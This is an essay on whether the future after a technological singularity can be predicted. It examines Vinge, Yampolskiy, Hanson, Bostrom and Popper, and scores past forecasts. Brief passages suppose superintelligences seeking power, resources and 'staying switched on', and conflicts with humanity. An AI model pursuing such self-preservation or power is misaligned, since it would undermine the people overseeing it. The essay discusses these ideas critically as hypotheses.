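Predicting something, imagining it as a possibility, and understanding it once it is explained are three different abilities. Twain could not have predicted the internet, but he came close to imagining it in an 1898 story, which described a device connected to the world's telephone lines that let anyone watch what was happening anywhere on Earth. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list message from 1998, points out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898 either, and says that Vinge's worry was about "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". A goldfish lacks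 all three abilities, so evidence that people predict badly is not enough to show that they are in the same position.

### Four reasons to expect failure

People who believe that prediction fails beyond the singularity give four reasons, often without separating them. People may be less intelligent than the minds whose behaviour they want to predict. Events may move too fast for anyone to observe them and correct their models. Understanding the new world may require concepts that nobody has yet. And present models may fail because they describe a world that people run.

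One argument in *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) is that people already cannot model their environment as fast as it changes, so they act on unreliable models and make the system less stable. In a 2008 interview printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge described a much more extreme case, a "hard take-off" that is over in about a hundred hours. He thought it imaginable partly because, as he recalled, the Slammer computer worm had reached nearly every accessible target in the world within about 20 minutes.

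Rapid change makes old observations less useful. If an ability doubles every year, six-month-old measurements are too low by a factor of 1.4. If it doubles every month, they are too low by a factor of 64. But a forecaster who knows the doubling time can correct for the delay. Similarly, chemists can calculate how much energy an explosive will release, even though it goes off faster than anyone can react. Speed is a much bigger problem for people who have to watch and adjust than for forecasters whose theory remains reliable throughout, though it may leave no time to act on the forecast.

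Missing concepts also hide some things and not others. A physicist in 1850 could not have forecast the transistor, because nobody had discovered the electron. The same physicist could have forecast, correctly, that no machine in 2026 would put out more energy than it took in. (Karl Popper based a general argument against predicting history on the impossibility of knowing future discoveries in advance.)

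The most serious difficulty is that present models depend on human behaviour, and it would arise even if the machines were no more intelligent than people. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a statistical relationship measured under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Replacing the people would be a much larger change. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker but only minutes to copy a program that does the same job, so any forecast of wages that assumes a slowly growing workforce would then fail.

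But economists can change that assumption and keep others. Robin Hanson did so in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world in which computer copies of human brains do most of the work. He applied ordinary supply and demand to workers that anyone can copy, and concluded that wages would fall to roughly what it costs to run a copy. His forecast depends on many other assumptions, including that the copies still behave much like people, but others can examine and dispute it. They couldn't do that if all economic reasoning failed beyond the singularity.

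### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to prove that a less intelligent predictor must fail. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person and argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
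3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is narrower than Vinge's. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals, but he explicitly allows for predictions that are better than random.

Being able to predict the machine's decisions does not quite prove that a person is as smart as the machine, because the person might use a tool. An engineer who ran an exact copy of the machine on the same inputs would learn what it decides without being able to work out any of the decisions unaided. One can reply that the copy is then doing the thinking, but the proof then holds only for people without such tools. In practice, the engineer would also need to know in advance which situations the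 machine will meet.

Even if the proof is sound, it does not establish a prediction horizon, because its conclusion also holds for minds much simpler than ours. Nobody can predict every decision a cat makes, but people live with cats successfully because they can predict, for example, that a hungry cat will come when someone opens a tin. There would be a prediction horizon only if the unpredictable decisions were the ones that matter.

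Some predictions about superintelligent AI are probably too general to be useful for safety. A prison guard may be sure that a clever prisoner will try to escape and still guard the wrong window. Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that people can make AI safer because they can predict some things about the machines they design.

Yampolskiy also mentions results from computer science that seem to support a more general pessimism about prediction. Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some particular way. Stephen Wolfram has argued that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. These limits apply to ordinary software too, so they cannot explain why prediction would fail at a singularity in particular. Yampolskiy also cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who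 found that some systems of the kind Wolfram describes become predictable when described in less detail. Similarly, nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but people can predict how its pressure will change when it is heated.

### The result of a chess game

Chess shows how someone can predict what a superior mind will achieve without predicting what it will do. The standard rating formula gives a player's expected score in one game as

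E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the number of rating points by which the opponent is ahead. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Against someone rated 800 points higher, the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01.

| Opponent's lead in rating points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |

In a hundred games, the weaker player can expect about one point, from a single win or a couple of draws. The stronger player's moves are much harder to predict than the result. Someone who guessed each of them with 90 per cent accuracy would get all 40 right in a 40-move game less than 2 per cent of the time. With 50 per cent accuracy, the chance is about one in a trillion. A wider gap in skill makes the result easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to guess. Yampolskiy makes the same observation about Deep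 Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers knew it would try to win but did not know what it would play on each turn.

This kind of prediction requires a known goal. A grandmaster teaching a child may lose on purpose, in which case the formula can't predict the result. Similarly, the forecast that a superintelligence will get what it wants has almost no content unless we know what it wants.

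It also requires a closed game like chess, where the rules fix every legal move and allow only three results. Nobody has a list of the legal moves in politics or biology, so a superior mind might succeed by a method no one had thought of, or produce a result that people would not know whether to call a win. A chess rating also summarises many games against other rated players, whereas a new kind of mind has no record outside the tasks people have tested it on.

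Skill also counts for less in some games than in others. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Even in chess, a competent amateur with a king and queen will beat any opponent who has only a king left. People who use the chess example to argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence therefore have to show that the conflict would depend heavily on skill, and that people would not start with a decisive advantage. Both may well be true, but neither follows from a rating formula.

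### What a singularity is in physics

Vinge told Lightspeed that he thought of the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, because the situation seemed a little like a black hole. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is where a falling object's path ends after a finite time and the equations give no way to continue it. In the simplest black holes, the curvature of space and time grows without limit there. Most physicists take this as a sign that general relativity is incomplete, and expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace it under such conditions.

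An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light or other signal can reach the outside. General relativity still works at the horizon, and an astronaut crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special. Outsiders could not see what happened to the astronaut next, but physicists can predict it. Someone who fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, for example, would reach the singularity within little more than a minute of crossing the horizon.

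Writers on the technological singularity often treat a singularity, where a theory fails, and an event horizon, which blocks the view, as interchangeable images. Neither fits very well. Outsiders can never receive a signal from behind an event horizon, but anyone who lives through a technological singularity will be able to look around afterwards. And a theory that fails at one point may still work on either side of it. In general relativity, the universe begins with a singularity, and cosmologists cannot describe the first instant. Yet in 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that heat from the early universe should survive as faint radiation, which radio astronomers detected in the 1960s. They had the advantage, though, of living after the Big Bang, when its results could be observed.

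In 1998 Vinge gave a milder account of the singularity, in which "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary" but nothing becomes infinite. This account matches how physicists use the term. It also undermines the claim that prediction fails beyond the singularity, because someone whose model fails should try to build a better one.

### The dispute of 1998

Vinge remarked that most of his critics in the symposium Hanson organised disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was used to people who doubted instead that machines could ever match a human mind.

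Hanson objected to ranking minds along a single line, on which each can understand only those below it or close to it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have a general language and sciences of mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Hanson (1998) had put this more bluntly in *Incomprehensible Minds* in July 1998, writing that if superintelligences were to us as we are to ants, this would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". He also noted that groups of people already understand and manage things that no single member can. He expected "a fog of possibilities" that thickens the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than a sharp horizon.

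Hanson's argument works well against the goldfish comparison, but general ability does not guarantee understanding in practice. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every calculation a large language model uses to choose a word. At one operation a second, this would take thousands of years, and the person might still have no idea why the model chose that word. Hanson also thought that people could grasp any new concepts the best minds required, if someone explained them. But a superior mind would have to be willing to explain them honestly.

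Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, replied that a future is predictable to some extent whenever we have grounds for giving its possible outcomes different probabilities. In 1996, for example, it was reasonable to think Bill Clinton would very likely beat Bob Dole, though nobody knew for certain. Nielsen proposed starting with what even the most powerful AI could not do. It could not, as far as anyone can tell, send signals faster than light. It could not copy an unknown quantum state, a limit that physicists derived in 1982 from principles they had known since the 1920s. No ordinary computer can solve large instances of some problems, such as Succinct Circuit Value, in a practical time. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if people could state it and measure success, but he accepted that Nielsen's examples showed otherwise.

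Such limits assume that present physics is right, at least in the conditions where people have tested it, which is a much safer assumption than any about motives. But the limits are loose. Light can cross the Earth's diameter more than twenty times a second, so knowing that nothing can go faster is almost no help in predicting how people will live. Nielsen admitted that these constraints were arguably not the interesting ones, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

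In the debate after the symposium, recorded by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney used his opponents' comparison with insects to argue that people might predict some of what superhuman minds do, at the level of detail that people can handle. He said that an insect's instincts amount to a simple model of the world that deals with people fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and so sometimes escape capture. Lice and cockroaches have thrived in human company without understanding anything about it.

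Finney chose successful insects as his examples. The Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of perhaps trillions of insects in the 1870s, but it was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers had ploughed and flooded the valleys where it laid its eggs. The farmers did most of this without meaning to harm the locust, and its instincts could not have warned it. Insects also acquired their useful rules through natural selection over countless generations, as those without the rules died. People would have to get their model of superhuman minds right much sooner. Finney showed that a partial model is possible, but it could omit what matters most.

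### Bostrom's attractors

Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody can know whether an action now will make that world better or worse, so there is no reason to try to bring about a good one. Vinge did want people to try, and said in his replies that if the transition is slow, thinking about superhuman minds is "a matter of life and death". But nobody can consistently give advice about which kind of singularity to aim for while insisting that its results are completely unknowable. Bostrom's point does not prove that the future is predictable, because people might in fact be unable to guide it.

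He then predicted, among other things, that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This assumes that fast interstellar travel is practical and that the superintelligence has an aim that more matter and energy would always help it achieve. A machine whose only aim was to keep the Earth's climate stable might have little reason to colonise other stars. The prediction is more likely to hold if there are many superintelligences, because only one needs to have such an aim, provided no one can stop it.

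Nobody has seen such a sphere expanding from anywhere else. That may mean that intelligent life is rare, or that Bostrom's assumptions are wrong. In his interview with Kelly, Vinge favoured the idea that older civilisations have become too weird for us to interact with. By the time of his replies to the symposium, he thought self-destruction would explain the silence better.

A second prediction was that if several independent agents compete, economic rationality will make some of their behaviour predictable. Economists can say a good deal about competing firms without knowing what their managers are like. But the reasoning assumes that resources are scarce, that no agent dominates the others, and that agents have clear boundaries. Vinge questioned the last assumption in 1993 when he asked what happens when pieces of a self "can be copied and merged". It is hard to tell who is trading with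 whom if competitors can quickly merge and split.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was to predict the long-run future by finding out what the builders of the first superintelligences care about. He thought that because people will create these minds, or become them, people should be able to influence what the minds want. With advanced technology, the minds could then make the world fit their values. Each plausible set of values would have an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour, and the world would probably settle into one of these states.

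This works only if the builders can give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom thought in 1998 that failing to do so would take "a serious mistake", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is largely about how easy that mistake would be to make. Companies now shape an AI model's behaviour mainly by training it, and they cannot fully check what it has learned. The proposal also assumes that the machine's values stay fixed, which Bostrom took for granted, and that one set of values wins, although several groups might compromise or go to war instead. If any of these assumptions fails, knowing the builders' values may be little help in predicting the result.

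Even if they all hold, the forecast may be very abstract. Bostrom conceded that it might be hard to calculate, for example, which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and that people might be unable to imagine living in such a world. In that respect, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop us from predicting much of what they do.

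One can also try to predict a machine's behaviour without knowing its values. More energy and computing power would help a machine achieve almost any large goal, and so would staying switched on. Yampolskiy overstates this when he writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on such intermediate goals. The argument is plausible for a machine with an open-ended goal and a long time to pursue it, but a machine whose only goal is to answer one question and then stop has much less reason to seek power. So this prediction, too, depends on knowing something about the machine's goals.

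### How far Vinge retreated

Vinge responded to this criticism by retreating to a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He told Hanson that he had no decisive argument against the idea that human-level minds could understand higher ones in a general way, and that he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but receive extraordinarily good intuitions from an enormous amount of unconscious processing. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, however.

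Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he couldn't see why Vinge still liked the word. Later in the debate, as Finney and colleagues show, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This criticism is fair. The claim that we can't know what happens after superhumans arrive is interesting but hard to defend, and almost anyone can accept that they would bring big changes.

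Vinge later went back on this retreat, telling the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In the 2008 interview with Orban, he said he held more firmly than most people that we cannot see beyond it, and he repeated the goldfish comparison.

By then Vinge had added a qualification, which he credited to the roboticist Hans Moravec. At the 1982 conference, Moravec told him that people who took part in the change and became more intelligent along the way would be able to understand it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge accepted that this could make his claim moot. The qualification may comfort people who expect to take part, but it doesn't help with forecasting, because those deciding now whether to build superhuman machines have only their present intelligence to work with.

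### Certain of the event, ignorant of the aftermath

Vinge seemed sure that the singularity would come, based on theories that, by his own account, would stop working when it did. This is consistent, because a forecast can be sound if it uses a theory only where the theory holds. For example, an engineer may use equations for an intact dam to calculate that it will burst if the water rises another metre. Those equations stop applying once the dam breaks, and the engineer may have no idea which houses the flood will reach.

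But the theories have to hold all the way up to the event. If machines gradually take over research, companies and government before any of them is superintelligent, models of how people invent and compete will start to fail before the singularity, and forecasts based on those models will become less certain.

Vinge himself made a prediction about what happens beyond the singularity. In 1993 he expected the first superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones, on an ever shorter time scale. That is a claim about what superhuman minds will choose to do and manage to achieve. He could not know this if such minds were completely unknowable, so either his prediction has no basis or people can predict at least one very important thing about superhuman minds.

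Promises about life after the singularity are harder to reconcile with ignorance. Suppose that someone is 99 per cent sure that a singularity will happen. For any outcome, such as the end of death from old age,

P(outcome) = 0.99 × P(outcome, given a singularity) + 0.01 × P(outcome, given none)

To be 90 per cent confident of the outcome, this person has to put its probability after a singularity at about 90 per cent or more. That figure has to be based on knowledge of what happens afterwards, which the prediction horizon is supposed to rule out, and not just on certainty that the singularity is coming. Forecasts of doom require the same kind of knowledge. Complete ignorance doesn't make an outcome 50 per cent likely either. Someone who treats every future they list as equally probable will give each one a half if they list two, but a tenth if they list ten.

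Vinge was fairly careful in his claims about immortality. In 1993 he wrote that it "would be achievable", but only in a passage about what people could hope for if they could tailor the singularity to their wishes. He later told Lightspeed that a lifespan of a thousand years would be "easily doable" with the technology that follows a singularity, and that people could probably achieve it without one, so his confidence seems to come from ordinary biology and medicine. Both remarks concern what would be possible, and a superintelligence that could keep people alive for a thousand years might not do so.

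Veitas and Weinbaum come closer to a contradiction. They call the singularity an event that nobody can grasp even metaphorically, "much less to predict", but they expect abundance to be one of the most important consequences of the future, with everyone able to take survival for granted. They reduce the conflict by making the forecast conditional on humanity avoiding disasters that could destroy it, and by writing about the "brink" of the singularity rather than what lies beyond. Even so, abundance requires more than better technology. Somebody must also share the output, and wants must grow more slowly than the means of satisfying them. The forecast therefore depends on assumptions about the motives of whoever, or whatever, controls the resources.

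Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 symposium combined the two attitudes most openly. Asked what life will be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Asked whether the singularity is a good thing, he answered "Yes". He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is ultimately good and more likely to act on it. He admitted that if morality is not a matter of truth, he could be "suicidally wrong". But his "Yes" was a prediction about how those beings would behave, and he had no better basis for it than for describing life among them.

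## Popper's argument against predicting history

Vinge thought that prediction would fail once superhuman minds arrived. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict the long-run course of history even without superhuman minds, because they cannot foresee what they will discover. If he was right, nobody can know that a singularity is coming.

Popper attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its future. His main target was Karl Marx, but he also counted Plato, Hegel and John Stuart Mill as historicists. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he thought the arguments he had developed by 1935 showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted it by logic alone.

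### The argument in five steps

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

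In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus could not know what later generations would learn about farming and birth control. Marx's case differs because his own books added to what people knew. Capitalists could learn from them why workers would revolt, then make reforms to prevent it. A forecast of superintelligence could make itself false in the same way if it frightened governments into stopping the research.

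Popper's argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and he did not think it ruled out every social prediction. The argument applies to a singularity about as fully as it could to any event, because a singularity would consist largely of new knowledge and its effects.

### Why nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Popper found it convincing in itself because, if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof, and published one in *The Open Universe* (1982), which argues that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

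Suppose someone asks a computer to print on Monday an answer that it will first reach on Friday. It can print the answer only if it has worked it out by Monday, in which case it did not first reach it on Friday. A faster computer could supply the answer, but the two machines together form a larger predictor, which cannot predict its own future results either. A society whose members share their findings is also a predictor, so it cannot predict its own future knowledge. In *The Open Universe*, a review in the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith considers the point about computers reasonable.

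But a predictor can know a lot about a result without knowing the result itself. A computer calculating pi cannot print the trillionth digit before it has computed it, but its operator can estimate when it will reach that digit.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration of the second step in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it in the future. MacIntyre was arguing against managers and social scientists who base their authority on a claim to predict how people will behave. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces MacIntyre's long critique of the human sciences to the anti-elitist humanism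 of the first British New Left.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know but do not know yet, then nobody knows any of it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. Similarly, a professor who tells a class that they cannot know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to is right, but has not shown that the exam contains any such questions. The essay accepts that large surprises will probably continue, because there have been so many in the past. That is a good reason to expect them, but it is evidence from experience, not the logical proof that Popper claimed.

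### Predicting a capability without its method

MacIntyre's forecaster could have made a less specific prediction without inventing the wheel, for example that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that then took four people. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build one.

The Human Genome Project shows how precise such a forecast can be. When it began in 1990, its planners expected to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. Their machines were much too slow and expensive, and the planners could not have specified the ones that later did most of the sequencing, which went on sale in the late 1990s. The project finished in 2003, two years early, except for about 8 per cent of the sequence, which researchers could not read until 2022. Popper's argument would have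 ruled out only a description of the later machines, not the planners' forecast of a capability, a date and a price.

This was an easier case than most because biologists already had a method that worked on short stretches of DNA, they knew roughly how long the whole sequence was, and governments paid for the work. In 1969, American campaigners called for a cure for cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. Their goal was just as easy to state, but no existing method could achieve it just by becoming faster and cheaper.

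Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it would do, so a forecaster can predict one without having a design for it. If present methods need only more computing power and steady refinement to produce superintelligence, the forecast is like the one for the genome. If they need an idea that nobody has had yet, it is more like the one for cancer, and Popper's argument is a much better reason to doubt it. Logic alone cannot settle which is true, because the question is about AI research.

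The third step also doesn't follow from the first two, because new knowledge can strongly influence a quantity without making it unpredictable. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for the year 2000, which was within about 3 per cent of the actual figure. Its demographers could not have known how the high-yielding wheat and contraceptive pills of the 1960s would affect population. They were partly lucky, since population first grew faster than they expected and then more slowly. A forecast can succeed without anticipating the discoveries that affect the outcome if their effects are small or roughly cancel out.

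Forecasters can also predict a rate of progress. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels. They assumed that each cost falls by a steady percentage on average but also receives a random shock every year. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error of a forecast made τ years ahead, measured on a logarithmic scale, is about

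σ√(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. With 20 years of data and yearly shocks of about 10 per cent, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.3 after 5 years, 1.9 after 20 years and 3.8 after 50.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from past dates with only the data available at the time, and the errors were about as large as expected from the model. They did not need to know which inventions had made each technology cheaper. Their results are a good reply to the claim that Popper's argument makes all technological forecasting worthless. They help singularitarians less, because the method predicts the cost of technologies that already exist and assumes that whatever has been driving the cost down will continue.

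### Laws and trends

Popper had a separate objection to such assumptions. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he takes up the historicist's question of why scientists can predict an eclipse but not a revolution, and answers that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can say that water will boil if someone heats it enough. An economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal sales.

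To predict something unconditionally, one also has to know that the conditions hold. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict a rash. Over long periods, the conditions stay in place only if the system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system has all three properties because vast regions of empty space protect it from outside interference, but modern society has none of them.

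Popper thought historicists overlook this because they mistake trends for laws. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a pattern in a particular place and period that lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints his example from Marx, the tendency for societies to accumulate factories and machines, which Popper thought would hardly continue if the population were falling rapidly. He accused historicists of a "poverty of imagination" for failing to imagine conditions in which their favourite trend would stop. Von Foerster's population curve is an example of such a trend, since it depended on prosperous people having more children, and they began to have fewer.

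The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* goes further and says that neither conditional nor unconditional predictions can be based on trends. This is too strong if it means that trends are useless for forecasting, because a forecaster can estimate how likely a trend is to continue. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that one of the conditions the trend depends on will fail. The trend then has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, 36 per cent of lasting twenty and 13 per cent of lasting forty. The 5 per cent is a judgement that could be badly wrong, but a forecaster who states it has at least considered how the trend might end.

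*Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that the historian and ecologist Peter Turchin draws a similar distinction between prediction and prophecy. He calls an unconditional statement about the future a prophecy. Turchin builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests them against historical data to find out which are wrong. His work shows that a science of history is possible on terms Popper could largely have accepted, but such a science would not establish that a singularity must come.

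### Are there laws of technological progress?

Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that had inspired historicists. Henry Adams mistook such a trend for a law when he called his law of acceleration as definite as any law of mechanics. Kurzweil has a better case for his law of accelerating returns because he offers a mechanism, which in Popper's terms makes it an explained trend, though still not a law.

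Popper also pointed out that scientists have to test a proposed law on new instances, whereas the evolution of life on Earth and the history of human society have each happened only once. Someone who has watched a single caterpillar, however carefully, cannot predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Yudkowsky's 1998 claim about every intelligent species in the cosmos has the form of a law, but there are no instances to test it on.

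Chalmers's argument fits Popper's account of science much better, because its conclusion that superintelligence will follow "absent defeaters" is a conditional prediction. To turn it into the strong inevitability claim, someone would have to show that no defeater will occur over several decades, whatever people learn or decide in that time. Popper thought nobody could have that kind of knowledge.

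Popper allowed for technological predictions, which tell people how to get a result. He would call a statement that a typhoon is coming a prophecy, and a statement about how to build a shelter that will survive it a technological prediction. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity on the border between the two. It looks like an engineering project because people would bring it about through their own ingenuity, but it is also supposed to show the permanent limits of human reason.

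The economic historian Graeme Donald Snooks made the charge of historicism directly in 2020, in a chapter on whether the singularity is a scientific concept or, in the words of its title, "the construct of metaphysical historicism". As Fisher and Severini report, he argues that the models Kurzweil and others use cannot support their conclusions. Snooks is not a follower of Popper, though. He wants a better dynamic model of human history and published *The Laws of History* in 1998, so Popper would probably have called him a historicist too. His criticism of Kurzweil can be right even if his own laws are no better, but it is a criticism of Kurzweil's particular theory of history, whereas Popper argued that no theory of this kind could work.

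### Berlin on responsibility

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to historical inevitability on moral grounds. In *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture published in 1954, he argued that if vast impersonal forces determine what people do, it makes no sense to praise or blame them for it. He also argued that people who profess determinism still judge one another as though they could have acted differently, and that taking it seriously would mean giving up much of their ordinary moral language. He did not claim to have proved determinism false.

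Horner, in *Googling the Future*, applies Popper's argument to Kurzweil. He notes that Kurzweil says there "will" be no distinction between human and machine after the Singularity, without a cautious "may". Horner thinks this kind of futurism devalues human choice and people's collective ability to shape technology.

Berlin's objection does not show that the singularity is avoidable, since a belief can have bad moral consequences and still be true. It also fits some singularitarians better than others, because Berlin was attacking the idea that outside forces determine people's choices. The strong inevitability claim is only that the transformation will happen whatever people choose, so they may choose freely even though they cannot prevent it. They can still be responsible for what they do. If ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot an innocent prisoner, none of them can excuse himself by saying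 that the other nine would have killed the prisoner anyway. Similarly, an engineer cannot excuse building a dangerous machine by saying that a competitor would have built it.

Horner also concludes that technological forecasting is "essentially fraudulent". That goes much too far, because a forecaster who publishes a range of outcomes and checks how often the results fall inside it is not deceiving anyone. The charge is fairer against forecasters who promise a particular future and never say what would show them to be wrong.

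### Predictions that nothing will happen

If nobody can predict future knowledge, nobody can rule out a future discovery. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, a leading expert on the structure of the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a London street. Rutherford knew what physicists could do in 1933, but he was wrong because he could not take into account the chain reaction, which nobody had yet thought of.

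Popper's argument therefore applies equally to confident predictions that machines will never transform human life and confident predictions that they must. Saying that no researcher this century will overcome AI's present weaknesses is also a claim about future knowledge. Well-tested laws of nature can rule out some machines, and a sound proof that no machine could ever match human abilities would rule out others, but a list of unsolved problems cannot show that a machine is impossible.

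The argument rules out certainty for either side, but it does not make the two outcomes equally likely, so the two sides still have to compare their evidence.

The strong sceptics in Fisher and Severini's classification seem to follow Popper most closely, because they refuse to make long-range predictions. The last chapter of Margaret Boden's short introduction to artificial intelligence (2018) is about the singularity. Most of it covers obstacles she thought singularitarians had failed to understand, and she described herself as sceptical of this kind of long-term thinking in general. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years and doubted that anyone could say much about its effect on research beyond that.

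The obstacles Boden listed were a good reason to reject anyone's certainty that human-level AI was near. But if long-range prediction is impossible, they could not also show that she was right to think it was far away, because that depended on how soon researchers would overcome the obstacles. Acemoglu's forecast that AI would have only a modest effect on the economy within ten years is less exposed to this problem because it covers a shorter period, but researchers can still discover a great deal in ten years.

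Refusing to predict is also hard in practice. A government that approves a power station with a forty-year life, or sets the rules for a pension fund, has to assume something about the economy of the 2060s. If it plans as though AI will change little, it is relying on a forecast, even if no one has written it down.

Popper advised against grand plans based on a supposed course of history. He recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which a society tackles one problem at a time, watches for unintended effects and corrects its mistakes. This approach suits a gradual transformation, in which governments can change the rules as they see what AI does, much better than a sudden one, in which people may have no time to correct a mistake. Deciding whether to prepare for a sudden transformation requires estimating how likely it is, which is a long-range prediction of the kind that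 Boden refused to make.

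## How forecasts of a singularity have fared

People have been predicting when superhuman machines will arrive since the 1960s, and some of the predicted dates have passed. These forecasts are hard to score because most early forecasters gave no probability and many described the event vaguely.

### Good and Vinge

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If Good meant 60 per cent, he scores 0.36, while a sceptic who said 10 per cent scores 0.01. But events with a 60 per cent chance fail to happen two times in five, so a single miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

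Vinge gave more than one date in his 1993 essay. He expected superhuman intelligence "during the next thirty years", which means by 2023. He noted that the writer Charles Platt had observed AI enthusiasts making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a date that keeps moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Later in the essay, he wished he could watch these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests about 2013.

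Vinge's thirty-year forecast failed, but his window of 2005 to 2030 is still open. As he predicted, the event did not happen before 2005, and 22 of the window's 26 years have now passed without it. The window is the fairer forecast to score because Vinge offered it to remove an ambiguity, but its length also makes it much easier to satisfy.

The runaway progress that Vinge meant by the singularity had not come by December 2026, when people still directed the research at the leading AI companies. On a looser reading, the singularity might already have happened, because Vinge counted people with sufficiently close links to computers as possible superhuman minds, and a mathematician working with a 2026 AI system can do things that no unaided mathematician could. But he also wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence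 test, and he plainly didn't think the singularity had arrived then.

### The symptoms Vinge listed

Vinge also described signs that the singularity was approaching, including the automation of "higher- and higher-level jobs". AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics and do a good part of the work of AI research, but they have automated whole jobs much less than tasks. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025.

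Another sign was that predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true, but so far they haven't. Todd thinks most people have underestimated AI, yet he finds no large effect on employment or GDP. Forecasters don't expect one soon either. Philip Tetlock (2026), a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, and his co-authors asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, in line with demographic change.

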